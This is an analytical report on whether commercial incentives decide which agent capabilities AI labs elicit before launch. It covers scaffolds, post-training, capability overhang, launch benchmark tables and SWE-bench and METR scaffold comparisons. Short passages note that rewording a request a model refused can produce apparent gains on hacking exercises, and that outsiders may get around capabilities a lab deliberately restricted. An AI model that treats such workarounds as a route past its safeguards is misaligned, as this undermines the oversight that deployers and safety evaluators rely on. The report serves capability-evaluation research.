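# Do commercial incentives decide which agent capabilities AI labs bring out before launch?

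## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open web pages and edit files, then read the results and choose the next step. How well an agent performs depends on the model and on how much work people put into getting the model to show what it can do. This work, called elicitation, includes prompting, tools, extra computing at run time and further training for the task. It takes money and staff time, so a developer has to choose where to spend them.

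The companies that build the largest AI models, usually called labs, sell access to them and compete for customers and attention. On one view, labs work hardest on abilities that bring in revenue or produce a good number for the launch announcement, especially coding, and leave other abilities for outsiders to find after release. If so, launch scores understate some abilities far more than others, and we could predict which ones from the labs' commercial interests. That matters to anyone who relies on a lab's own tests to judge how dangerous a model could become in other people's hands.

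### From a trained network to a working agent

A lab begins with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably apply it to a user's task. In post-training, the lab shows the model examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely. A simulated task with its grader is called a training environment. Programming suits this method well because a computer can check the model's code against a set of tests in seconds.

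The lab runs the model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is ordinary software. The simplest scaffold passes the model an instruction, runs the command the model writes, returns the output, and repeats. More elaborate scaffolds keep notes for the model or run several copies and compare their answers. The lab also limits how much computing the model can use at run time, and a higher limit allows longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts. Some developers tune the model and scaffold together, as Cognition did for its coding agent SWE-1.5 (*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, 2026).

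By launch day, the lab has fixed the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the mix of tasks used in post-training. It has also chosen a default scaffold, the reasoning settings, which requests the model refuses and which customers get access. Outsiders can replace the scaffold, add tools and pay for more computing, but they can retrain the model only if they have the weights or the lab sells them a fine-tuning service. So they can fix a neglected scaffold fairly easily, but the effects of too little post-training may stay hidden until the lab's next model.

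People used to distinguish more sharply between what a model can do and what it shows. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, attributed capability to pre-training and behaviour largely to the fine-tuning that follows. That account is now dated, because improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to Heise's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, *AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training may create abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

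*ReCreate* (2026) gives one estimate of how much the scaffold alone can change an agent's results. It compared five leading open-source coding agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the 300 software faults in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The best agent fixed 147. Together the five fixed 184, but only 52 were fixed by every agent. *ReCreate* treats the 37 that the best agent missed and another agent fixed as faults that a better scaffold could fix. This slightly overstates the potential gain, since one agent run five times would also fix some extra faults by luck. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a wider gap from a 2025 forecasting study, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of faults.

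Not every part of a scaffold helps. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, cites a test by Lin and colleagues that measured the parts separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools added 3.3, and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools) added 2.2, while the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) subtracted 2.3. *Harness Engineering* also includes a suggestion, labelled as a guess, that success rises more and more slowly as scaffolds become more complicated.

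In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss improvements that need no better base model. They separate gains from more computing at run time, from systems such as scaffolds, and from assets the developer never had, such as classified data. They argue that performance depends strongly on finding the best scaffold, which the developer may not do before release. They also concede that most products built on frontier models do not advance the frontier. Opinion is divided on whether scaffolds add less to stronger models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* starts from the hypothesis that they do. Goemans and colleagues expect this for simple tools but think complex systems may gain more as the base model improves.

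A scaffold can also contain knowledge that the model lacks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model wrote scaffolds for a weaker one on puzzles about what other people believe. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's score by 0.423, to 0.912 out of 1. The strong model had worked out the structure of the task once and written it into the scaffold. It would be odd to call all of that gain a hidden ability of the weaker model, and the same doubt applies to gains from a scaffold carefully built by a human expert.

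### The overhang argument

The suspicion that labs release models without knowing everything they can do predates the current agents. Willison (2023) records Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saying that the new GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", meaning that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of its abilities.

Gabriel Alfour made the general case in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, "We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad". He pointed out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. He argued that untapped ability should accumulate because labs now race to the next model rather than exhaust the present one, and that safety rules triggered by a test showing a dangerous ability would therefore take effect too late. In his replies, he added that even an hour spent learning to write better prompts brought massive returns,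 and that testers who want to rule out a danger have to get more out of a model than engineers can today or will over the next several years.

This gives no reason to expect more untapped ability in one field than in another, but a commenter in the thread suggested one. The commenter guessed that Anthropic had put less reinforcement learning into running a shop or operating a computer through its screen than into coding, because coding earned it a lot of money and screen use, as far as the commenter knew, existed only as a demonstration. The commenter also estimated that scaffolds for such experiments had probably received at least ten times fewer hours of work than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. As support, the commenter cited *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of its model Claude running a small office shop, which attributed many of the mistakes to missing scaffolding. The commenter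 granted that screens are a clumsy interface for a language model and that equal spending would not close the whole gap. These were an outsider's estimates, with no budget figures behind them.

Another commenter replied to Alfour that the overhang had probably stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4. The commenter argued that large-scale reinforcement learning does a decent job of eliciting easily reached capabilities, at least on the kinds of tasks labs train on. Capabilities on messier tasks, where success is hard to check, might remain under-elicited. Assuming the model could do as well on those tasks as on the trained ones would give a rough upper limit on the shortfall. Vast spending on run-time computing might also produce capabilities six to twelve months early, but they would be too expensive to be practical.

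The two comments conflict less than they seem to, because if labs choose their training tasks by what sells, the total overhang can shrink while the remainder is concentrated in unprofitable fields. The main question is how much training on one task improves performance on another, and the second commenter admitted that the exact transfer is hard to work out. A more thorough sceptic in the thread saw no substantial overhang anywhere, arguing that current models fail because they lack raw intelligence and that a prompt crafted for one task adds the intelligence of the person who wrote it.

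The commercial claim is that labs direct effort towards the capabilities that bring sales and publicity, that this effort uses up the easy gains, and that gains remain in the capabilities that received little effort. Publicity favours much the same capabilities as sales, since agent benchmarks focus heavily on programming. The claim fails if labs direct effort for other reasons, such as safety rules that require them to elicit dangerous capabilities, or if outsiders keep finding large gains in coding too. It also fails if a neglected capability improves anyway because a favoured one did.

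### Rewarding one task out of several

Economists have a standard model of what happens when rewards cover only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested basics and drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and the burden on the worker depends on the total effort. More effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome, so a bonus for the first draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat wage can therefore be the best contract. If a builder's unmeasured care is essential to a renovation, any bonus for finishing on time is harmful, because the builder shifts all attention to the deadline.

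The result reverses when tasks help each other. C₁₂ measures how much harder extra work on one task becomes as effort on the other rises. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, and the employer should weaken the reward for the measured one. If it is negative, work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, and the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis only partly applies to AI labs. They ask what an employer should pay, but customers, investors and journalists together set a lab's rewards. They also focus mainly on tasks that nobody can measure, rather than tasks that nobody buys. Their account of how workers respond to uneven rewards still applies.

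*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models how work on one capability carries over to others. A benchmark designer gives each test item a weight, listed in v, and the lab divides its effort among pre-training, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. The lab's best response produces expected scores of Mv, where M is a table that records how easily the lab can raise scores on the items. The entry for two items is large when a single activity improves both, so the score on an item with zero weight still rises if the same activity improves a weighted item. The study's measurements come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how large these shared entries are for agents.

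Suppose a lab has 30 units of effort to split between coding and a niche tool. Each point of score is worth 10 to the lab in coding and 1 in the niche tool, and both scores follow the same curve of diminishing returns, 100(1 − e^(−effort/10)). The lab gets the most value by putting about 26.5 units into coding and 3.5 into the tool, for scores of 93 and 29. If an outsider adds 10 units of effort after release, the score rises by about 4.5 points in coding or 45 in the niche tool.

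If half of the coding effort also counts towards the niche tool and the split stays the same, the niche score is about 81 at launch and the outsider's gain falls to about 12. The table adds three variations on the same invented numbers.

| Invented case | Coding at launch | Outside gain in coding | Niche tool at launch | Outside gain in niche tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units, no carry-over | 93 | 4.5 | 29 | 45 |
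| Half of coding effort carries over, same split | 93 | 4.5 | 81 | 12 |
| Half carries over, lab chooses its best new split | 95 | 3 | 78 | 14 |
| 60 units, no carry-over | 98 | 1 | 84 | 10 |
| 30 units, equal value, niche tool improves four times as slowly | 82 | 11 | 28 | 16 |

In the third row, the lab does best by putting all its effort into coding, yet the niche tool still scores 78. A lab can therefore neglect a tool entirely for commercial reasons and still leave only a small overhang, provided that enough of its coding work carries over. The 60-unit row bears on the second commenter's point. A richer lab shrinks both gaps, but the niche gap stays ten times the coding gap, in line with the ratio of their values.

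In the last row, the lab values both tasks equally, but the niche tool still launches at 28 because it is harder to improve. That is almost the same score as in the first row, where the lab neglected it. A reader therefore can't tell from a low launch score alone whether a tool was neglected or hard to improve. The outsider's ten units help distinguish the two cases, since they add 45 points to the neglected tool and 16 to the harder one.

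### Reading an outside gain

The best test of the claim is the post-release gain, which is how much better outsiders make a model perform on a task than its developer reported at launch. This evidence is strongest in a same-model comparison, where only the scaffold, tools or computing budget change. If the claim is true, outsiders who put similar effort into each task should find small gains on tasks that attract customers or press coverage and large gains on other tasks. A benchmark with a launch score near the maximum needs separate analysis, because a model that scores 93 out of 100 can gain at most 7 points, whatever the reason for its high score.

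The comparison fails if the model has changed, and providers sometimes retrain a model and keep its name. When GPT-4's answers about prime numbers appeared to get worse in 2023, Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that later fine-tuning might have altered them, perhaps as a side effect of new limits on what the model would say. An improvement between two dates can also come from the lab's further training.

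Larger computing budgets are harder to judge. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) deliberately used simple methods (more text for the model to work through, compression of its earlier notes and repeated submissions) and described the results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computing can achieve. An outsider who spends ten times the lab's budget may get a gain that the lab knew about but thought too expensive to advertise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the machines alone can move coding scores by several percentage points, so it could account for the outsider's 4.5 points in the invented coding case.

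Many of the outsiders who publish gains also sell the scaffold that produced them. They choose the benchmark, the baseline and often the best run, so an independent replication is much stronger evidence than an announcement. Leaked answers can distort the comparison in either direction. If public test questions enter a model's training data, its launch score rises and little room for improvement seems to remain. If an outsider's agent can look up the solutions online, part of the gain is false. Refusals also create false gains. A model that refuses a hacking exercise scores zero on it, so rewording the request may produce a large gain that isn't due to weak effort by the lab.

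A finding of no gain also calls for caution, because outsiders may not have tried very hard to produce one. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 4,766 papers, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier of its time on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Where a real gap remains, commercial neglect is only one possible explanation. Another is that the task is hard to grade. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and nobody has a quick automatic test for sound business judgement. Coding is both lucrative and easy to grade, so its strength fits either explanation. Tasks where commercial value and ease of grading differ are more telling. One example is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string. A computer can grade that instantly, regardless of commercial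 demand.

Training may also be unable to give a model what a scaffold adds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained student models to do without the scaffold that their teachers used. Students of the same size performed worse than their teachers, though larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's proof applies to models that reason only briefly, and it relies on an unproven assumption from complexity theory that shallow circuits cannot solve certain search problems. So for scaffolds that carry out a search, some of the gain from outside scaffolding could remain no matter how much effort goes into training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls how far elicitation works "a messy empirical question".

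Missing tools are a more mundane cause. A model cannot operate a specialist program without a connection to it, and the lab may lack the licence, data or expertise to build one. An outsider who has all three will get a large gain quickly. The missing connection counts as neglect only if the lab could also have obtained what it needed but decided the market was too small.

Finally, a lab may deliberately hold back an ability, even one that would sell very well, by leaving it out of training, teaching the model to refuse or limiting access. The place to look for evidence of this is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at launch. If the card shows that the lab measured the ability at full strength and then restricted it, outsiders who later get more from the model are getting around the restriction, not finding an ability the lab overlooked.

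## What labs advertise and what they pay to train

The commercial claim assumes that labs put most of their work into abilities that attract customers or good publicity. The best evidence would be a comparison of a lab's training budget and revenue in each domain, but labs rarely publish either breakdown. They do publish benchmark scores with each new model, which at least show which abilities they want buyers and journalists to notice.

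### Three launch tables from autumn 2026

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, has 40 rows of scores under nine headings. A headline benchmark is supposed to compare a lab with its rivals, so the last column below counts the rows that also give a score for at least one Anthropic or Google model.

| OpenAI's heading | Rows | Rows with a rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 7 | 6 |
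| Coding | 6 | 6 |
| Alignment | 6 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 3 |
| Academic | 4 | 4 |
| Science and health | 4 | 1 |
| Computer use | 3 | 3 |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Long context | 2 | 0 |

Coding has only 15% of the rows, fewer than professional work, but rows under other headings also depend on software skills. The five cybersecurity rows are about finding and exploiting flaws in programs. One professional row covers data science, and one academic row, Terminal-Bench Science, sets scientific tasks at a command line. Together with the coding rows, these make up 13 of the 34 rows outside alignment. Another professional row, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combines several tests. OpenAI cited an earlier version, but the current one has ten tests, including two coding tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*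 (2026).

The last column fits the commercial claim better than the row counts do. OpenAI compared itself with rivals on every coding and computer-use test but on only one of the four science and health tests. It even ran Anthropic's models on its own internal database-migration test. The missing comparisons elsewhere may have practical causes, though, such as Anthropic's restrictions on biology requests.

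OpenAI advertised cybersecurity scores even though most customers could not buy the ability behind them. It ran its main exploit tests with the production safeguards off, and the version it launched refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. This is unusual, because publicity and sales usually favour the same abilities.

Management, law, teaching and running a business over weeks or months have no rows of their own. Law appears only in an endorsement from Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. Persuasion and an agent's ability to copy itself and survive without help have no rows either. Labs report some dangerous abilities in their system cards instead. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological weapons, automated AI research and covert influence campaigns.

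Anthropic's pitch for that model was narrower than OpenAI's. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) begins its discussion of performance with three software examples: a 680,000-line code migration, faster loading for a web application, and a game built from a single prompt. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, named six of the benchmarks in Anthropic's comparison: three in coding, two in science and general academic knowledge, and one, GDPval-AA, in professional work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) added AutomationBench, an office automation test from the software company Zapier, and described GDPval-AA as covering tasks from 44 occupations. Journalists chose these seven benchmarks, so percentages based on them would be unreliable.

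Google aimed at much the same buyers. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's new model as one for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that the benchmark table had four coding tests and groups for knowledge work, science and mathematics, long documents, cybersecurity and multimodal tasks. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated fact-checking site, later counted 19 rows in the table that Google published on 13 October, and noted that Mashable had counted 18 (*Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text*, 2026). If that table still included the four coding tests, they made up about a fifth of it.

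Google's table includes law only as part of a composite, the Vals Index, on which Google claimed first place. The index measures economic impact in fields that include finance, coding, law and tax, according to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A buyer cannot tell from the total score how good the model is at legal work.

All three labs therefore advertise office work nearly as prominently as coding. This affects the later cases, because labs may compete in 2026 over an ability they had reason to ignore in 2024.

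Benchmark scores may also be losing some of their advertising value. At the launch of Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that small differences in score no longer track differences in real use, Mynavi News reported. Franzen thought that labs were increasingly competing on useful work per dollar. A lab that competes on cost will try to finish tasks with less computing, which could leave room for outsiders who are willing to spend more, including in coding.

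### Training budgets and revenue from coding

A launch table is weak evidence about training, because a lab can include a test it didn't specifically prepare for. OpenAI made one direct statement about effort, crediting Astra's office skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments". It described a model that follows a company's templates and produces polished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It didn't give a budget or say how this training compared in size with the training for code. Still, presentations are harder to grade automatically than code, so OpenAI seems to have followed demand despite the difficulty.

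The share of revenue that comes from coding is no easier to work out from outside. Labs charge for tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and the price is the same whether the customer wants a program or a contract. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for Astra at launch. Anthropic charged $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, according to Franzen. OpenAI's subscriptions cover both coding and general use. Only the labs' usage records would show how much of the money comes from programmers. Labs clearly compete for them. Digital Trends described OpenAI as racing ahead with Codex, its coding product, while Claude remained a favourite among developers.

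Labs have a reason besides sales to train models to write code, since they are large software companies and can use the models themselves. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when Google announced it, according to InfoCom. Their projects included moving code from the languages C and C++ to Rust, and finding changes that could free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reported that some of the migrated projects had more than 800,000 lines of code. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 internally by having it rewrite HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic.

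A lab with no coding customers would still want a model that could do this work. Strong coding ability therefore isn't good evidence that labs choose which capabilities to elicit based on *sales*, although saving engineers' time is also a commercial motive. Tasks that a lab could sell but has no use for itself would be a better test.

### How agent benchmarks compare with American jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on where developers focus their attention. It compares the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the American labour market, divided into 1,016 occupations.

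They built two classifications from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. The first sorts work by domain, from 23 broad job families down through occupations to specific tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries in accounting. The second sorts work by skill, from four broad categories down to 41 activities. For each benchmark task, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the instructions and the classification and asked it to pick every branch that applied, so one task could count towards several domains.

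The researchers classified 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They sampled each benchmark in batches of five until further batches added little that was new. This shrank the biggest benchmarks most. ColBench went from 20,020 tasks to 860, and WebShop, a shopping test, from 12,251 to 300. The stopping points stayed stable when the researchers shuffled the sampled tasks and repeated the procedure 500 times. The study's percentages therefore describe the variety of benchmarks in circulation better than they describe the raw number of tasks.

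They estimated each domain's economic value by multiplying its employment by its median pay, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A Claude model labelled each work task in O\*NET as digital or physical.

The benchmark tasks fell overwhelmingly into the computer and mathematical domain, and most of those were programming. This domain accounts for 7.6% of American employment. Three others involve mostly digital work but hardly appear in the benchmarks:

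| Domain | Digital share of its work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column is out of 19,179 examples, almost twice the number of sampled tasks, probably because a task counted once for each domain it matched and 77.1% of tasks matched more than one. If so, law had fewer than 60 matches across all 43 benchmarks.

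The benchmarks covered skills just as unevenly. Their tasks were concentrated in getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how important the activity is to it. Few tasks involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

GPT-5's labels are the weak point, and people checked only some of them. In the main text, Wang and colleagues report that two human annotators and the model agreed on 90.9% of the domain labels and 89.3% of the skill labels in a sample of 90 tasks. Their appendix describes a different check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, and reports agreement of 92% and 93%. The two descriptions don't match, but agreement is roughly 90% in both.

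An error rate that large could badly distort a share as small as 0.3%, but it is unlikely to overturn the main finding. Even if the true share were three times as high, law would still have only about 1% of the examples. Most of the disagreements were about vague tasks, such as a request to build a music recommendation system, which could belong under media or computing.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how complex a task agents can finish without help. They grouped each agent's clicks and commands into meaningful steps and measured complexity by the number of steps. They defined an agent's level of autonomy as the largest number of steps at which its success rate still exceeded a chosen threshold. A language model compared tasks at neighbouring levels and rated the one with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of cases.

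Agents showed greater autonomy in design than in software engineering, where success dropped sharply as the number of steps increased, despite the attention the field receives. The records came from different agents working on different benchmarks, so this was not a controlled comparison. Most domains outside computing, business and office work had few tasks of more than six steps, a finding that is more useful for assessing the commercial claim. Outsiders who got much more out of a model in one of those domains would have trouble proving it, because no demanding test exists to measure the gain.

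### Commercial value and ease of grading

The lack of management benchmarks is a problem for the commercial claim. Management is highly digital, and Wang and colleagues single it out as economically valuable, yet benchmarks barely cover it. If commercial incentives determined which work got attention, management ought to be near the top. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the gap to "methodological convenience". People build benchmarks for work such as programming, where they can write clear instructions and check the answer automatically. Management rarely allows either.

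This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the mismatch between benchmarks and jobs and didn't test it. They didn't rate each domain for ease of grading and check whether the ratings predicted the number of tasks. Other explanations would fit the same pattern. For example, people who build benchmarks may know more about programming than about law.

The study also counts published benchmarks and contains no figures for lab spending. Wang and colleagues assume that benchmarks are a primary driver of agent development but don't measure this. University researchers with no agents to sell built many of the 43 benchmarks, so we can infer little from their neglect of management about what a company with customers would do.

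A large wage bill also doesn't mean a large market for AI. It measures what employers pay managers, who spend much of their time dealing with people and take responsibility for the results. A firm might pay for an agent that drafts reports long before it pays for one that makes decisions. The claim about commercial incentives concerns what labs can sell now, and programming could easily be worth more than management in current sales.

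Ease of grading may still influence labs through publicity, because they can only advertise scores on tests that exist. If researchers build tests that are easy to grade and labs compete on them, labs will train more for easily graded work, whether or not it sells. Labs can avoid this by building their own tests. OpenAI built GDPval, which had the broadest coverage of any benchmark in the study.

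Inside a lab, the two explanations are hard to separate, because a sensible company considers both what an improvement is worth and how much it costs. The invented example in the previous section makes the difficulty precise. Let v be the value of one point on a task, r the ease of improving at it, and x the effort the lab puts in, so that the score is 100(1 − e^(−rx)). A little more effort then adds points at a rate of 100re^(−rx), and each point is worth v. A lab that wants the most value for a fixed budget will move effort between tasks until the last unit is worth the same amount, λ, on all of them. Rearranging gives:

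- points still missing at launch: 100e^(−rx) = λ/(vr)
- points gained per unit from a little more effort: 100re^(−rx) = λ/v

The first line contains both value and ease, while the second contains only value. That is why the launch score alone could not separate the two in that example. Suppose management is worth as much to a lab as coding but is much harder to improve. The model will launch with a lower score in management, but an outsider who does a little extra work on each will gain about as many points in management as in coding. If outsiders gain much more in one skill than in another from the same small effort, that points to a difference in value.

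This result assumes that the lab put some effort into every task, that training on one task doesn't improve another, and that outsiders work as efficiently as the lab. The first assumption is the most likely to fail. If a task is so hard to grade that the lab skips it, outsiders will gain less than the formula predicts, and low demand will be harder to detect.

One improvement in OpenAI's table seems better explained by easy grading than by customer demand. Under "Professional", OpenAI lists a test of reading printed string quartet music, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and Astra scored 0.84. Few customers probably want this ability, but a computer can easily grade it by comparing the transcription with the correct notes. The improvement may also be a by-product of better vision, since Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a computer screen, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored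 76.9%.

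## Coding benchmarks and what outside scaffolds still add

If labs focus on the capabilities with the most customers, outside scaffolds should add less in coding than in any other area. This prediction is fairly easy to check because two public benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have scores for the same model in several scaffolds.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source software projects. The agent receives a report and a copy of the project, finds the faulty code and edits it. A grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the repair counts only if it passes them. The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified keeps 500 that people checked for clear instructions and working tests, all from twelve Python projects.

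The grader scores only the edits the agent submits, so a flaw in the scaffold can make the agent fail even after the model has solved the problem. *ReCreate* describes agents that committed their changes to the project's history too early, leaving the final submission empty. Adding a check of the submission before the agent finished raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

Scaffolds also differ in how many decisions they leave to the model. SWE-agent gives the model a command line and editing tools and lets it choose each step. Agentless imposes a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it, and validating the repair. One of the simplest scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and leaves nearly every decision to the model.

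### OpenAI's training against METR's scaffolding

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, compared a lab's work with its own. METR first ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold on 195 tasks. The raw pre-trained model succeeded on 5% of them, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

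METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold, adding tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, did worse than METR's basic scaffold.

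The study probably overstates OpenAI's contribution somewhat. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and better prompts might have raised the 5%. METR also couldn't retrain GPT-4 freely, because OpenAI sold only a limited fine-tuning service. Coding was only part of the test. Programming and system administration made up 41 of the 195 tasks and 36% of the weighted score, while question answering and reasoning made up 61%.

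METR suggested that dangerous abilities might be less similar to the tasks OpenAI had already optimised for, which would leave more room for easy improvement. This is close to the claim that commercial incentives decide which capabilities labs bring out before launch, but the evaluation tasks weren't chosen to test that claim.

### The spread between scaffolds on SWE-bench

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, collected SWE-bench Verified scores for many pairs of model and scaffold. The table below uses their figures. The fourth column shows the net reduction in failures from the worst scaffold to the best, as a share of the worst scaffold's failures. For GPT-4o, the failure rate fell from 76.8% to 61.2%, or by about a fifth.

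| Model | Lowest public scaffold | Highest public scaffold | Reduction in failures | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 20% | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 30% | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 21% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 17% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 3% | 80.9% |

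The spread shrinks from 15.6 percentage points for GPT-4o to 0.8 for Opus 4.5. Much of that is because higher scores leave less room for improvement. Measured by failures, the scaffold's effect is nearly the same from GPT-4o to Opus 4 and differs only for Opus 4.5.

The result for Opus 4.5 comes from two scaffolds, and its mini-SWE-agent run used extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason for longer. With medium reasoning, mini-SWE-agent scored 74.4%, and the better scaffold had 12.5% fewer failures than that. Guo and colleagues also give a combined range of 73.2% to 77.6% for "Opus 4/4.5", but the bottom figure is for Opus 4 and the others are for Opus 4.5, so the range reflects a change of model as well as a change of scaffold.

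Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a similar problem. Its lowest score is labeled June 2024, while the survey's notes list its other entries under the October 2024 version wherever they specify one. If all the others used the October version, their scores range only from 49.0% to 53.6%, and Anthropic's update may account for much of the apparent 20-point gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also has six entries, and six scores will usually spread further than two.

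The last column supports the commercial claim better than the narrowing spread does. Wherever the survey gives a developer's own score, no public scaffold beats it. The same holds for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 76.2% in Google's scaffold and 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent. Guo and colleagues attribute the developers' lead of 2 to 4 points on recent Claude and Gemini models to prompt design, extra computing and choosing among several candidate repairs. Labs had apparently done the scaffold work themselves on a benchmark they advertised, and outsiders were catching up with the launch score.

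Scaffolds might also score alike because their makers copy one another. *Harness Engineering* compared the source code of eight coding agents in April and July 2026. Over that quarter, Codex adopted Claude Code's names for the points where users can run their own scripts, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, added support for Claude Code's plug-ins. Similar scores from similar scaffolds don't rule out that a much better one could be written.

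### Why five scaffolds together flatter the sixth

In the *ReCreate* comparison, five GPT-4o agents together fixed 37 more faults than the best one did alone. Their joint total may not be a score that a sixth, better-designed scaffold could reach.

Luck alone could produce a gap of that size. If GPT-4o had a 20% chance of fixing a certain kind of fault on any attempt, whatever the scaffold, the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With 78 such faults, one agent would fix 15.6 on average and five identical agents would fix 52.4 between them. The difference is about 37, the same as in the *ReCreate* count, even though the scaffolds in this example are equally good. Differences between the real agents may account for some of their 37, but the total isn't enough to tell how much.

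A single agent would also have to know which attempt to submit. The joint total counts a problem as solved if any member of the group solves it, but an agent without access to the hidden tests has to choose using its own tests or judgement, and will sometimes discard the right repair. The design choices may also conflict. A strict sequence of steps can keep an agent on task but can also stop it from following up a good lead. A fair estimate would require running the best scaffold five times, letting it choose one answer without the hidden tests, and comparing the result with a new scaffold given the same amount of compute.

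### Claude Code and Codex in METR's tests

SWE-bench repairs are fairly short jobs, and the labs' coding products might have a bigger advantage on long ones. METR measures how well an agent handles long jobs by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these products with METR's general-purpose scaffolds.

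METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a very simple loop, on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with METR's Triframe scaffold on GPT-5. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR then recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what would be expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

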